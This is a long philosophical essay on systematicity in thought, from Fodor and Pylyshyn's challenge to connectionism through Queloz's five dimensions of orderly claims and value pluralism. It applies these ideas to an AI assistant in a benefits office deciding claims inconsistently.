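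Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote in 1988 that there were no serious proposals for how a network's representations could have parts. Tensor products are such a proposal. A network that uses them to store one of the two sentences has everything it needs to store the other. Smolensky also denied that he was merely implementing a symbol system. He wanted networks to process tensor products by weighing many soft constraints at once rather than applying rules one after another, and he thought a network that only imitated a symbol system would be just as brittle as the system it imitated.

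But nothing about networks in general requires this method, so a designer has to choose it. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Smolensky himself accepted that symbol systems are systematic with essentially no extra work, while networks need considerable ingenuity. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin insisted in 1990 that a theory must show that the symmetry holds as a matter of law. Tensor products do not meet that condition, and it is doubtful that anything does.

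### Whether symbol systems explain it either

In an earlier book, *The Systematicity Arguments*, Aizawa argued that symbol systems do not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) retells his main example. A machine has symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loving, hating and fearing. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of these sentences in reverse. The meaning of each sentence depends on its parts and their order, yet the machine can represent John's loving Mary and cannot represent Mary's loving John. Having recombinable symbols therefore does not ensure that a mind can recombine them in every way.

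Connectionists and their opponents can both repair their theories by adding an assumption that excludes such cases. Aizawa compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could account for this only by assuming that their motions are tied to the Sun's, and the rest of his theory gave no reason for that assumption. In Copernicus's theory, the two planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so they can never appear opposite it. Aizawa thinks that a good explanation of systematicity would have to be like Copernicus's, and that neither side has one.

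This may be too much to ask. Phillips (2007), reviewing the book in *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, expects modellers to blame the standard rather than their theories. Aizawa concedes that philosophers cannot say in general what a proper explanation is and have to argue from historical examples. Science also explains things in other ways, such as explaining why water freezes by describing what it consists of. The movements of planets may be a poor guide to the study of the mind.

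Goodale and Mascarenhas answer more directly that symbol systems are systematic by default. In a plain symbol system, any three names can fill the three places in "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Someone who wanted a system that understood this sentence but not "Bill introduced Claire to Ann" would have to divide the names into two groups and add that only names from Ann's group can come first. That rule is strictly more complicated, and the designer would need a reason for it. Networks have no corresponding default, because a network that represents the sentence about Ann need not have a separate representation of Ann.

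The symbol theory also explains why the thoughts that a person is able to think together with one another have the same subject matter. The ability to think that John loves Mary does not come with the ability to think that quarks consist of gluons. As Aizawa observes in his later paper, the theory needs no additional assumption to explain this, since thoughts that share their parts must be about the same things.

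The "by default" answer saves the argument but weakens it. The argument now shows only that symbol systems explain systematicity more simply than networks do, not that networks cannot explain it. This advantage grows with the size of the language. With two names, a list of all four sentences is as simple as any alternative. With a thousand names, the list has a million entries, while the symbol system needs only the names and one rule. But a network without room for a million entries would also have to find something shorter, so training might lead networks to systematic solutions by default. An argument about networks in general cannot show whether it does.

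### Whether structured thought needs an inner language

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that people think in an inner language with its own grammar. Evans also held that thoughts have structure, but he did not draw this conclusion. His generality constraint, which Queloz quotes, is a condition on crediting someone with a thought. A person who can think that a is F must also have the conceptual resources to think that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of. For example, someone who can think that Ana is employed, and who knows what it is to be retired, must be able to think that Ana is retired.

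Fodor could conceive of a mind with only one thought of such a pair, but Evans holds that we shouldn't describe such a mind as having even that one. On his account, the structure of thought consists in the abilities people exercise when they think. Someone who thinks that Ana is employed exercises an ability to think about Ana, which they can use in other thoughts, and an ability to think about employment, which they can also apply to Ben. Evans says this does not commit him to the view that thinking involves symbols.

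Queloz argues against Fodor that although people can observe the structure of thought in what others say and do, it does not follow that each person privately manipulates symbols with the same structure, because a cause need not resemble its effect. Natural language may even be useful because it gives thinking a structure it would otherwise lack. Fodor and Pylyshyn had themselves made a similar point when they told connectionists not to expect thought to resemble the network of the brain, since rocks and rivers do not resemble the protons in them.

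This reply shows that the inner language is optional, but it offers no equally definite explanation in its place. Even if people acquire their concepts in connected bundles, as Queloz thinks, we would still need to know why this never leaves a person able to think one of a pair of related thoughts but not the other. And if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right to bet that animal thought is systematic too, the structure cannot come from natural language.

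Fodor also held that the parts of a thought have meanings fixed in isolation, and that these meanings and their arrangement determine the meaning of the whole. In a network, a pattern's meaning depends on its connections to other patterns, which seems to be another reason to think that networks are the wrong kind of system. Queloz, following the philosopher Robert Brandom, replies that Fodor conflates the claim that people can build larger thoughts from smaller ones by applying rules repeatedly with the claim that anyone can work out what the larger thought means from its parts alone. Recombination requires only the rules. Understanding a complex thought may also require knowing what follows from it and what it excludes.

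Queloz describes a detector that lights up whenever someone shows it an F. Its owner could sort everything into Fs and non-Fs and still have no idea what it means to be an F. A clerk whose lamp lit up for "habitual" claimants would be in the same position if nobody had told her how the office treats such claimants.

Fodor and Pylyshyn offered a test for views of this kind. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference works only if "slower than" has the same meaning throughout. Queloz can accept this, since a word can get its meaning from its connections with other words and still keep that meaning stable. But he also says that larger constructions can transform the meaning of their parts. If they did so freely, the inference would fail, so he needs some limit on how much a construction can change what its parts mean.

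### The practical reason for the demand

The benefits office has no theory of the human mind to defend, so none of this decides what it should ask of its assistant. Goodale and Mascarenhas agree that behaviour matters most directly for practical uses. The practical argument begins with Noam Chomsky's observation that most of the sentences people produce and hear are new to them. Aizawa traces Fodor's thinking partly to this observation. Most of the files in a benefits office are also new, even though they describe familiar things such as employers, dates and contributions.

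No office can test the assistant on every combination in advance. Among 200 people, there are 39,800 ways for one of them to employ another. Suppose the office tests 400 of these and the assistant gets them all right. If its abilities are connected, as people's are, this is good evidence about the other 39,400, but if it has only memorized separate cases, the office has learned about just the 400 it tested. Similarly, a clerk who can apply a rule with three conditions can apply one with two, and the office would like to rely on the assistant to do the same.

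The office therefore has a practical need for an explanation. A complete lookup table would serve it well, but nobody can write one for files that do not exist yet. To trust the assistant with those files, the office needs some reason to expect that the assistant handles new combinations by the same rules as old ones. The office might get this by studying the model's internal workings, or by running tests that swap names and roles at random and check that the answers change accordingly.

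The standard should allow for idioms. If a file says that Ben let Ana go, it means she lost her job, but an assistant that built up the meaning word by word would conclude that he had released her from somewhere. The standard should also allow for limits on memory and attention. People have these limits too, and hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" on first hearing. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that such failures do not show that a speaker lacks the rule, because people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. An office can use the same check when its assistant confuses employer and employee in a long file. If the mistake disappears when the assistant writes out who employed whom before deciding, it probably had the rule and lost track. If the mistake remains in a file of one sentence, the office has found a gap in the assistant's competence, and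 there may be others.

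## The case for demanding an integrated body of thought

An assistant can distinguish employers from employees in every file and still refuse Ana and pay Ben. Queloz wants a standard that this assistant would fail, so he uses five dimensions to grade how well its claims fit together. For each dimension, the table gives a small set of sentences that fails it but does well enough on the other four. In every row except the one on comprehensiveness, the office has to decide only the claims that appear in the set.

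| Dimension | What it requires | Sentences that fail it | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No contradictions | Everyone who has paid contributions for ten years qualifies. Nobody with a gap in their work qualifies. Ana has paid for ten years and has a gap. So Ana qualifies. So Ana does not qualify. | The two rules lead to opposite verdicts. |
| Coherence | Claims that support one another | Everyone who has paid for ten years gets unemployment benefit. Ana has paid for ten years, so she gets it. Every parent of three gets a housing grant. Ben has three children, so he gets it. | The two halves have no bearing on each other. |
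| Comprehensiveness | No gaps within the subject | Employees qualify if, and only if, they have paid for ten years. Ana is an employee who has paid for ten years. So Ana qualifies. | Self-employed people apply too, and nothing here settles their claims. |
| Principledness | General principles that cover the particular cases | Ana qualifies because her case is like Ben's. Ben qualifies because his is like Cleo's. Cleo qualifies because hers is like Ana's. | There is no general rule about what makes the cases alike. |
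| Parsimony | No more principles than necessary | Teachers who have paid for ten years qualify. Nurses deserve the same treatment as teachers, so nurses who have paid for ten years qualify. Drivers deserve the same treatment as nurses, so drivers who have paid for ten years qualify. Ana is such a driver, so she qualifies. | One rule for everyone would do the work of three. |

Coherence and principledness are hard to separate. A general rule supports every verdict that falls under it, so a principled set always has some coherence, and the set in the second row could fail on coherence only if it split into unconnected halves. An auditor who scored the five dimensions separately and added up the scores would therefore count some defects twice.

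Queloz condensed his list of five from longer ones. Nicholas Rescher named eleven marks of a system (listed in a Union of International Associations summary of his work), including wholeness, cohesiveness and mutual support. Several are near-synonyms. Hoyningen-Huene (2013), in *Systematicity*, set out nine respects in which scientific knowledge is more systematic than everyday knowledge. Queloz thinks the additional items either matter only in particular fields or fall under his five. This seems right for most of Rescher's list. But Hoyningen-Huene's nine include critical discourse and the generation of new knowledge, which are things researchers do and which nobody could detect by inspecting a finished set of sentences.

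### Degrees, trade-offs and the need for words

A rulebook with one conflict among five hundred rules is closer to being consistent than a rulebook with fifty conflicts, although a logician would call both inconsistent. Someone could grade consistency by counting the fewest sentences the office would have to delete to remove every contradiction. In the first set in the table, it would have to delete two, one of the rules and the verdict that follows from it. Queloz offers no such measure for any dimension, and no way to weigh one dimension against another. His scale can show that one rulebook is better than another on every dimension, but it often can't rank two rulebooks with different faults.

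Such cases will be common, because an improvement in one respect can make a system worse in another. The office can close the gap for self-employed people by adding a rule, which makes its rules less parsimonious. Or it can extend the employees' rule to everyone, but the wider rule may then conflict with its past decisions about freelancers. According to the Union of International Associations, Rescher thought that the drive for completeness forces people to tolerate some inconsistency.

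Rescher (2005), in *The Systemic Harmony of Fact*, compares the trade-offs in building a system to those in designing a car. Safety matters most, but nobody wants a perfectly safe car that goes only 1.75 miles an hour. Still, he argues that simplifying a system by ignoring awkward details betrays the whole enterprise, because a good system should follow the bends of the ground like a medieval trail, not cut through them like a modern highway.

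Somebody must put the claims and the rules behind them into words before they can be graded, because the conflict between Ana's refusal and Ben's award lies in those rules. Queloz traces this concern to Socrates, who distrusted whatever people could not spell out. Queloz's draft listed explicitness as a sixth dimension, but the published paper treats it as a demand that comes before the other five. Explanations also enter his account at this point. The change prevents an assistant from avoiding conflicts between its rules by never citing any.

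### An ideal that nobody reaches

Queloz's regulative ideal comes from Kant, who distinguished two uses of an idea such as the unity of nature. People use the idea constitutively when they treat it as a description of how things are, and regulatively when they treat it as a guide for further inquiry.

Kant illustrates the ideal of unity with astronomy. People first took the orbits of the planets for circles. When they found deviations, they looked for a law that covered those too, and arrived at ellipses. Comets seemed to follow parabolas, which are closely related to ellipses, and in the end a single cause, gravitation, accounted for all these paths. The ideal gave astronomers a reason not to settle for a list of exceptions, though nobody could have worked out the shape of an orbit from it alone. Kant says that people follow such ideas "asymptotically", coming ever closer without reaching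 them.

Kant also noticed that the search for system involves two competing interests, one in bringing many things under few concepts and the other in finding differences among things that look alike. Some researchers always look for the common kind and others for a further distinction, and each side believes it has seen something in the objects themselves. Kant advised treating both as maxims of inquiry, which can limit each other without contradiction. An office could take the same view of an auditor who wants fewer rules and a caseworker who wants more exceptions.

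Philosophers disagree about how binding the ideal is. Hamid (2023), in *Reason in Kant's Theory of Cognition*, argues that Kant treats his principles of unity as more than recommendations about method. Kant wrote that without the law that makes people look for unity there would be "no coherent employment of the understanding". Rescher, more cautiously, thinks that people should pursue a system but cannot guarantee in advance that their knowledge of the world will form one. Queloz justifies the ideal mostly by how order helps people, so on his view a machine has to pursue it only as far as somebody needs the result.

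A machine strives for order, in Queloz's sense, if it tends to produce claims that fit together and to repair those that do not. He compares this with the way people can describe a language model as striving for grammar because it tends to write grammatical sentences and correct its mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the language of goals in this way to explain and predict what complex systems do.

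The definition also counts repairs that a system makes after outside feedback, which seems too generous. Suppose Ana complains that refusing her conflicts with Ben's award, and the assistant reverses the refusal at once. This looks like a repair, but an assistant that gave way to every complaint would have done the same. An auditor should therefore include some complaints about conflicts that don't exist. If the assistant gives way to those as well, it is responding to the complaints, not to conflicts.

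### Whether thinking requires an aversion to contradiction

Queloz gives five reasons for wanting order, which he calls functions of systematisation. The most ambitious is the constitutive function, according to which nothing counts as thinking unless it strives for order to some extent. This is compatible with Kant's warning against constitutive uses of ideas, because Kant denied that people may treat the unity of nature as a known fact, whereas Queloz claims that pursuing unity is part of what thinking is.

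His argument uses a stick that looks straight in the air but bent when half under water. Taking two appearances to be of the same object partly means regarding a conflict between them as a problem, so someone who saw no need to reconcile these two would not be treating them as appearances of one stick. A creature indifferent to every such conflict would therefore have no thoughts about sticks or anything else.

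Queloz applies the same reasoning to how an observer interprets a machine. If a model asserts both that Ana qualifies and that she does not, and shows no tendency to resolve the contradiction, it becomes hard to say what the model believes, or whether it believes anything. He cites Bernard Williams, who observed that a person's beliefs come to look like mere "propositional moods" if they change too often for internal reasons rather than because the world has changed.

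The obvious difficulty is that psychologists have documented human inconsistency at length, yet nobody concludes that humans don't think. Queloz answers that thinking requires only striving for consistency. The philosopher Alex Worsnip develops a more exact version of this idea in *What is (In)coherence?*. On his account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if, by the nature of those attitudes, anyone who holds them all is disposed to give up at least one under "full transparency", which means roughly being fully aware of holding them. Much human inconsistency survives because people lack this awareness. A clerk may believe that gaps always disqualify a claimant, and also that the office was right to pay Ben, without ever having both beliefs in mind at once.

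However, people sometimes keep inconsistent beliefs even when they see the inconsistency. A careful historian believes every sentence in her new book, but she also believes, from experience, that a book of that length contains at least one mistake. She knows that these beliefs cannot all be true, and she sensibly gives up none of them. Philosophers call this the preface paradox. The historian cares about error and will correct any mistake a reader finds, but her case shows that being bothered by a contradiction does not always mean giving up a belief. Julian Fink raises other objections to Worsnip's account in *What (in)coherence is not* (2022), arguing that it cannot assess every combination of attitudes and that it counts people as incoherent merely for having a single attitude.

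Queloz does not need Worsnip's account, because he relies only on the weaker claim that no thinker is wholly indifferent to contradiction. That claim is plausible, but an assistant could satisfy it by repairing contradictions within each letter and ignoring those between letters. If the assistant contradicts in March what it told another claimant in February, both conversations may still involve real thinking, as they would if two clerks disagreed. But the contradiction casts doubt on whether a single thinker with a single outlook was at work in both. Resisting contradictions is also not enough to make something a thinker, since an ordinary database can reject a second date of birth for Ana.

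Queloz accepts that this function requires mainly consistency, with only limited coherence and principledness. He also says the demand comes from users. People who talk to an AI companion may want it to seem to have a mind, while programmers who ask for code don't need that.

His draft made a more practical case. There the corresponding function was to integrate different senses, as a robot must when it combines camera images, words and data about the position of its grippers. A robot that ignored a conflict between its camera and gripper data would drop things, whether or not it could think. The office has no comparable stake in whether its assistant thinks, so if it owes Ana an orderly set of decisions, it is for some other reason.

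### Understanding, accepting, criticising and learning

Queloz describes a detector that lets its owner sort things into Fs and non-Fs without knowing what it means to be an F. The example illustrates why understanding requires connections between claims. Order supplies these connections, which Queloz calls its hermeneutic function. This function carries over easily to AI because the understanding that matters is the user's. Scientists who receive only a hypothesis from an opaque network may not properly understand it until they see which observations support it and which general principles it applies.

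Rescher distinguishes two kinds of connection they might look for, those that explain a fact and those that give reason to believe it. A tree's species, soil and weather explain why it is a hundred feet tall. Its ten-foot shadow, when a ten-foot pole casts a one-foot shadow, is a reason to believe that it is. A model that supplied only reasons to believe could be convincing without being very enlightening. With either kind, though, the argument favours local order, because Ana can understand her refusal if she sees which rule it follows from and what else the rule implies, even if the rest of the rulebook is a mess.

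Order also helps people decide what to accept. Queloz calls this the epistemological function, and Rescher describes it as quality control. Consistency helps keep falsehoods out, and comprehensiveness helps keep people from omitting truths. The underlying argument is that the truth itself forms a system, so knowledge should form one too if it is to resemble the truth.

To show how tightly facts are connected, Rescher takes a noughts-and-crosses grid with a single cross, in the middle of the left-hand column. He lists seven facts about the cross, including that it is not in the right-hand column. If this fact is deleted, the other six are enough to restore it, and replacing it with its opposite requires rejecting at least one of them.

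This shows less than Rescher wants. A false description of the grid, with the cross in a corner, could be just as coherent. People can detect a false claim this way only if it conflicts with true beliefs they already hold, so the test is only as reliable as the beliefs they start from. Queloz cites the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen, who argues that systematicity does not guarantee truth about what nobody can observe, and that the real test of a theory is whether it fits the evidence. In *Systematicity is necessary but not sufficient*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes similarly argues against Hoyningen-Huene that homeopathy, creationism and climate change denial are highly systematic, yet the great majority of scientists do not accept them as science.

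Van Fraassen's reminder matters even more for AI. A language model can produce a dozen mutually supporting claims in seconds, so agreement among its outputs is weak evidence that they are true. If the assistant invented an employer for Ana, it could also invent matching dates and wages. Catching the mistake would require an outside record, such as her payslips.

The critical function helps Ana more than any of the others. When people try to fit their judgements together, they discover conflicts they had overlooked and have to revise something. Moral philosophers such as R. M. Hare and Shelly Kagan have used general principles in this way to dislodge prejudices. A judgement that nobody is willing to abandon can equally show that a principle is wrong.

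Queloz sees two uses for this in dealing with AI. A model can show users where their views conflict, and users can press a model to connect its outputs, which makes its errors easier to see. If the office had made the assistant state the rule behind Ana's refusal and then apply it to Ben's file, it would have found the conflict within minutes. This argument is stronger than the one about the stick because it requires no assumptions about whether the assistant thinks.

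Even so, orderly decisions can be unfair. An assistant that refused every part-time worker under one clearly stated rule would pass any test of consistency. Order helps in this case only because people can see the rule and object to it.

The remaining, didactic reason is that orderly material is easier to teach and remember. Queloz cites George Miller's finding that people remember new material much better when they can reduce it to about seven meaningful chunks. Rescher acknowledges this use of order but sets it aside, taking the monograph rather than the textbook as his model. The didactic reason applies well to AI, because a reader can keep asking an AI system how one fact bears on another, which a textbook doesn't allow.

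Queloz also lists persuasion as a didactic benefit, because people tend to find a coherently organised message more credible. But they may find it more credible even when it is false. A tidy, confident letter could discourage Ana from appealing against a mistake, so this benefit is worth having only if something else ensures that the content is right.

### The hard systematicity challenge

For these reasons, Queloz poses the hard systematicity challenge, which is to build networks that strive for order in all five respects. He argues that developers should aim for this to the degree that a use requires. In 2025 he judged that large language models had not yet met the challenge, though he thought the best of them were far more systematic than models of the GPT-3 generation, which tended to become incoherent in long conversations.

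Queloz's explanation is partly that training a model to predict the next word does not directly reward it for being systematic. He doesn't think this settles the matter, because a model might predict better by learning which continuations are consistent with the preceding text. Later training probably helps too, because developers select example answers that are at least not obviously disordered, and human raters are likely to mark down an answer that contradicts itself.

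But these pressures act mainly on single responses and do much less to keep a model consistent from one conversation to another. Queloz compares language models to newspapers as the satirist Karl Kraus described them, produced with too little regard for whether today's text contradicts yesterday's. The remedies he lists include training models directly for consistency, letting them retrieve facts from reliable databases, and having them check their own answers.

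He turns to this challenge partly because he believes Fodor and Pylyshyn's has become much less difficult. Goodale and Mascarenhas dispute that. They ran experiments on the network that had supposedly met the older challenge, and concluded that its successes were not systematic generalisation even by a purely behavioural standard.

If they are right, Queloz's challenge becomes harder to meet but no less relevant, because if a system mixes up who employed whom, nobody could trust it to notice when two claims about employment conflict.

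## The case against demanding full systematicity

The idea that order brings people closer to the truth assumes that truths form one connected web. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave this as a reason for optimism about AI in a 2024 interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*. Klein asked whether telling truth from fiction would take a new kind of system, and Amodei doubted it. He said the base version of Claude 3 Opus added 20-digit numbers with about 99.9 per cent accuracy, although people on the internet get such sums wrong far more often. He thought it was simpler for a model to find the rule of addition than to learn to be right nine times in ten. He expected the same to hold more widely, because "all the true things are connected in the world", while lies do not fit in.

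Queloz accepts much of this for subjects such as geography. But Amodei had mentioned inaccurate political views as well as inaccurate sums, and Queloz doubts that truths in ethics and politics form a web for a model to find. If they don't, demanding full systematicity would force a model's moral judgements to be more systematic than the moral truth is.

### What a connected web would offer

Rescher's noughts-and-crosses grid, with a single cross in the middle of the left-hand column, shows how a learner could use such a web. His seven truths are:

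1. There is exactly one cross.
2. It is not in the top row.
3. It is not in the bottom row.
4. It is not in the middle column.
5. It is not in the right-hand column.
6. It is not on a diagonal.
7. It is not in the middle square of the right-hand column.

Suppose the training data leave out the fact that the cross is not in the right-hand column. The cross is in neither the top nor the bottom row, so it is in the middle row. It is not in the right-hand square of that row, so it cannot be in the right-hand column. Queloz calls this recovery of a missing truth from the others self-completion. It has limits even here. If the data also leave out the last truth on the list, the cross could be on either side of the middle row. Nothing can replace the truth that there is exactly one cross, because facts about where one cross is do not rule out a second.

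Self-correction works similarly, because a false statement about the cross would contradict the rest of the list. Queloz compares this to a case in which witnesses agree on a false story, which eventually contradicts something the detective has established independently. Developers could also support self-correction by giving some sources extra weight.

A mistake can also spread to other beliefs, and Queloz takes an argument about this from the medieval philosopher Walter Burley. Someone who knows that Paris is west of Prague can infer that either Paris is west of Prague or Rome is not in Italy, because an "or" statement is true if either half is. If they later come to believe that Paris is not west of Prague but keep the "or" statement, they have to conclude that Rome is not in Italy. If they remembered why they had accepted the "or" statement, they would drop it too, so correcting errors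 requires keeping track of which beliefs support which.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether small models favour the truth when their training data contain contradictions. Each maths problem appeared twice in the data, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. The test measured the correct answer's share of the probability a model gave to that answer and all the possible errors. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would give the correct answer a 50 per cent share. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59 per cent when the errors were random, but 49 per cent when they all followed one false rule. Models trained on a mixture of real Wikipedia paragraphs and altered ones, in which every "France" had become "Japan", did not favour the real ones either.

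Scattered errors therefore fared somewhat worse, but organised errors mostly did not, except for one false rule of a different design. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Amodei could also reply that a false rule would eventually contradict other facts about the world, and that a small set of maths problems contains few facts for it to contradict.

Some philosophers doubt that even science forms a single system. Nancy Cartwright describes it as a patchwork of models, each suited to its own domain, rather than a pyramid with physics at the top. Queloz answers that each patch is well ordered and that all the models describe the same material world. He thinks no such shared world underlies values. He quotes David Wiggins and Bernard Williams, who denied that there was any "secret axiological ordering principle" for moral philosophers to uncover.

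### Four claims about values

Queloz's case rests on value pluralism, which he takes largely from Williams and Isaiah Berlin and divides into four claims. Suppose the benefits office could catch more fraud by reading claimants' bank statements. According to the first claim, protecting public money and respecting privacy are distinct values, and neither is a version of the other or of some master value.

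They also hold that such values can be incompatible. More staff or better software would not remove this conflict, because an office that could see everything would leave its claimants no financial privacy. Williams called it a "deep error" to suppose that all goods can exist together without loss. The written principles that developers give their models can also conflict in this way.

The values are also often incommensurable, meaning that the office has no common unit for measuring a gain in one against a loss in the other. Berlin and Williams added that no general procedure, such as a fixed ranking, settles these conflicts either. This doesn't make every choice arbitrary, because people can compare things without a single scale, as the philosopher Ruth Chang points out. For example, the office could have good reasons to put privacy first when it suspects a small overpayment, and public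 money first when it suspects an organised gang.

Pluralists conclude that nobody should expect truths about values to form a system. Queloz adds the historical argument that people inherited their values from many traditions that mixed haphazardly, so anyone who thinks those values form a tidy whole should explain how they came to do so.

Conflicts between values also feel different from conflicts between factual beliefs. Someone who discovers that two of their beliefs about geography conflict becomes less sure of at least one of them, but a person who decides to read the bank statements may be just as sure as before that privacy matters. They regret acting against that belief, and may apologize or offer compensation.

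If the pluralists are right, a model cannot fill gaps in its moral data the way it fills gaps in its geographic data. Filtering the moral data for consistency could even make the model worse, because it would remove real conflicts.

### Whether the conflicts are only apparent

Utilitarians hold that the only basic obligation is to produce as much utility as possible. Privacy and public money matter to the extent that they contribute to utility, so in principle the office could calculate what to do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell favours a version of utilitarianism based on people's preferences. Joshua Greene, a psychologist, is drawn to the theory partly because, before building values into machines, "we have to figure out how to make our values clear and consistent".

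On the Kantian view that Queloz describes, nobody can have an obligation they cannot fulfil, so if two demands cannot both be met, at least one of them was never a real obligation. A model that found the right moral theory could use it to correct and extend its moral data.

Regret is weaker evidence against these theories than pluralists suggest. A utilitarian can say that officials who feel bad about invading people's privacy are less likely to do it needlessly, so the feeling is useful whether or not they broke an obligation. Queloz doubts this position is stable, because people who see their other values as mere aids to utility might struggle to keep taking them seriously. That would make utilitarianism hard to live by, but it wouldn't show that the theory is false. The dispute remains open, so a developer who demands full systematicity in ethics is relying on one side being right.

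### Whether conflicting obligations contradict each other

Queloz describes truths about values as inconsistent, but they can conflict without being inconsistent. "In view of fraud, the office ought to read the statements" and "in view of privacy, the office ought not to read them" can both be true, just as a flat can be attractive in view of its rent and unattractive in view of its damp.

To get a contradiction, someone has to remove "in view of" and add further assumptions. Suppose a caseworker has promised to see both Ana and Ben at four o'clock, in different buildings:

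1. She ought to see Ana at four.
2. She ought to see Ben at four.
3. She cannot see both at four.

These statements contradict one another only if we add two principles. The first is that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. The second is that a person can do whatever they ought to do. Combined with the first two statements, these principles imply that she can see both, which contradicts the third statement. Anyone who rejects either principle can accept all three statements. Williams rejected the first.

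A model can report a conflict of values without contradicting itself. Of the five dimensions of systematicity, pluralism about values threatens consistency least. It damages coherence, principledness and parsimony, because truths about distinct values give one another little support and do not follow from a few principles. Queloz's argument about gaps in the data requires only that truths about values be this loosely connected.

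Even under pluralism, some judgments remain connected. If privacy counts against reading Ana's bank statements, it also counts against reading Ben's, unless their situations differ in some relevant way. Pluralism therefore does not justify the assistant in refusing Ana's claim and paying Ben's. The assistant applied different rules to similar claims rather than weighing one value against another. Even if it had been weighing values, equal treatment would have been one of them.

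### A model that lists conflicting values

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a model called Kaleido, described in *Value Kaleidoscope*, to represent such conflicts between values. They worried that AI systems learn averages and so lose these disagreements. They had GPT-4 list values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 situations described by people, and trained a smaller model on the resulting 218,000 items. Given a situation, Kaleido generates 100 considerations and discards the irrelevant or repetitive ones. It then scores how relevant each remaining one is and whether it supports or opposes the action. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, it can list honesty as opposing the lie and the friend's well-being as supporting it.

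People judged about 93 per cent of the largest Kaleido model's support and opposition labels to be correct. Its relevance scores did much worse, correlating at only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who thought a value relevant. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that Kaleido actually learned to predict what GPT-4 would list. Queloz objects that even a perfect prediction of what people find relevant would not settle what is most important to the person who has to act.

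Another version of Kaleido makes decisions by multiplying each value's relevance by its support for the action and adding up the results. In a simplified version, support counts as +1 and opposition as −1. If honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and the friend's well-being 0.8, the total is −0.9 + 0.8 = −0.1, slightly against the lie. An action opposed by a single value with a relevance of only 0.1 gets the same total. The sum puts all values on one scale, which pluralists reject, and it hides the difference between a painful choice and a trivial one, which Kaleido's list preserves. Sorensen and colleagues also found that situations were more likely to be ambiguous or controversial when the decision version was more uncertain, so users can treat its uncertainty as a sign that they should look at the list.

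### How far coherence helps in ethics

If Queloz is right, searching for coherence should not help a model much with moral questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method that can test this. A model labels many statements as true or false without seeing any human answers, and a search procedure changes the labels to raise this score:

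α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied the method to everyday moral judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. For all four models they tested, the labels agreed with people's judgements at least 81 per cent of the time, and more often than the chatbot versions' answers did.

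This is evidence that everyday morality has more structure than Queloz's argument suggests. But the models may have learned a coherent picture of what most people would say, which could exist even if the values behind it conflict. One of the two main benchmarks that Alizadeh and colleagues used also excluded ambiguous cases, so their results provide little evidence about dilemmas.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such techniques on a mix of solutions to maths problems and liberal and conservative political claims. They wanted the techniques to be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but none managed this reliably. A method that rewards agreement among answers may produce confident verdicts even where there is no definite answer.

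### What is left to the person who acts

Queloz concludes that the less systematic ethics is, the more people have to decide for themselves. If Paris is west of Prague, everybody should believe it, but someone choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting can know every relevant consideration and still have to decide which matters more to them. Chang says that such options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal either, so it wouldn't be sensible to flip a coin. An AI system can supply the considerations, but on Queloz's view it can't make the choice for the person.

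In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz responds to Muriel Leuenberger, who argues that the personal nature of such choices counts against building AI advisors tailored to individuals. Neither discusses benefits claims, and the argument fits those poorly because a decision about Ana's money should not express her clerk's character. If the values at stake conflict, a public body should decide which prevails in which circumstances, and the assistant should apply that decision to everyone.

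### Three hundred claims and one admission

Other objections to full systematicity have nothing to do with values. One is the preface paradox, about the historian who expects a mistake in her own book. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, she is 99 per cent sure of each, and whether one is true has no bearing on the others. The probability that all of them are true is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

Suppose a writer is 99 per cent sure of each of the 300 claims in her book, and the claims are independent. She should be about 95 per cent sure that at least one is false. If that is sure enough for belief, she has 301 reasonable beliefs that cannot all be true. Giving up the 300 claims would mean abandoning about 297 truths to avoid about three errors. If she instead gave up the belief that the book contains an error, she would be overconfident. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole book, she would need to be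 about 99.98 per cent sure of each claim.

Her probabilities are consistent. The contradiction appears only when she turns them into plain beliefs, so a model that reported probabilities could avoid it. An office cannot avoid it so easily, because it has to grant or refuse each claim. If it has made 300 decisions and each is 99 per cent likely to be right, it should expect about three mistakes, but it has no reason to withdraw all 300. It should admit that it makes mistakes and provide a good appeals process. With Ana and Ben, however, the conflict is between two particular files, so the office can look for the error in them.

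### Divided minds

In *Logic for equivocators*, David Lewis (1982) described how he once believed that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He attributed this to his beliefs being divided into fragments, each consistent on its own, that guided him in different situations. Because of this division, he did not draw conclusions from all three beliefs together, so the contradiction did not spread.

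In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) developed a theory of rational decision for fragmented minds. They represent one state of mind by several sets of probabilities, each of which applies under its own conditions of choice. The theory does not require a person to see every logical consequence of their beliefs, which nobody could do. Checking 300 yes-or-no claims for consistency by listing every combination of true and false would take 2³⁰⁰ lines, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. The theory requires only local coherence, which ensures that obvious consequences become available as a person's attention shifts.

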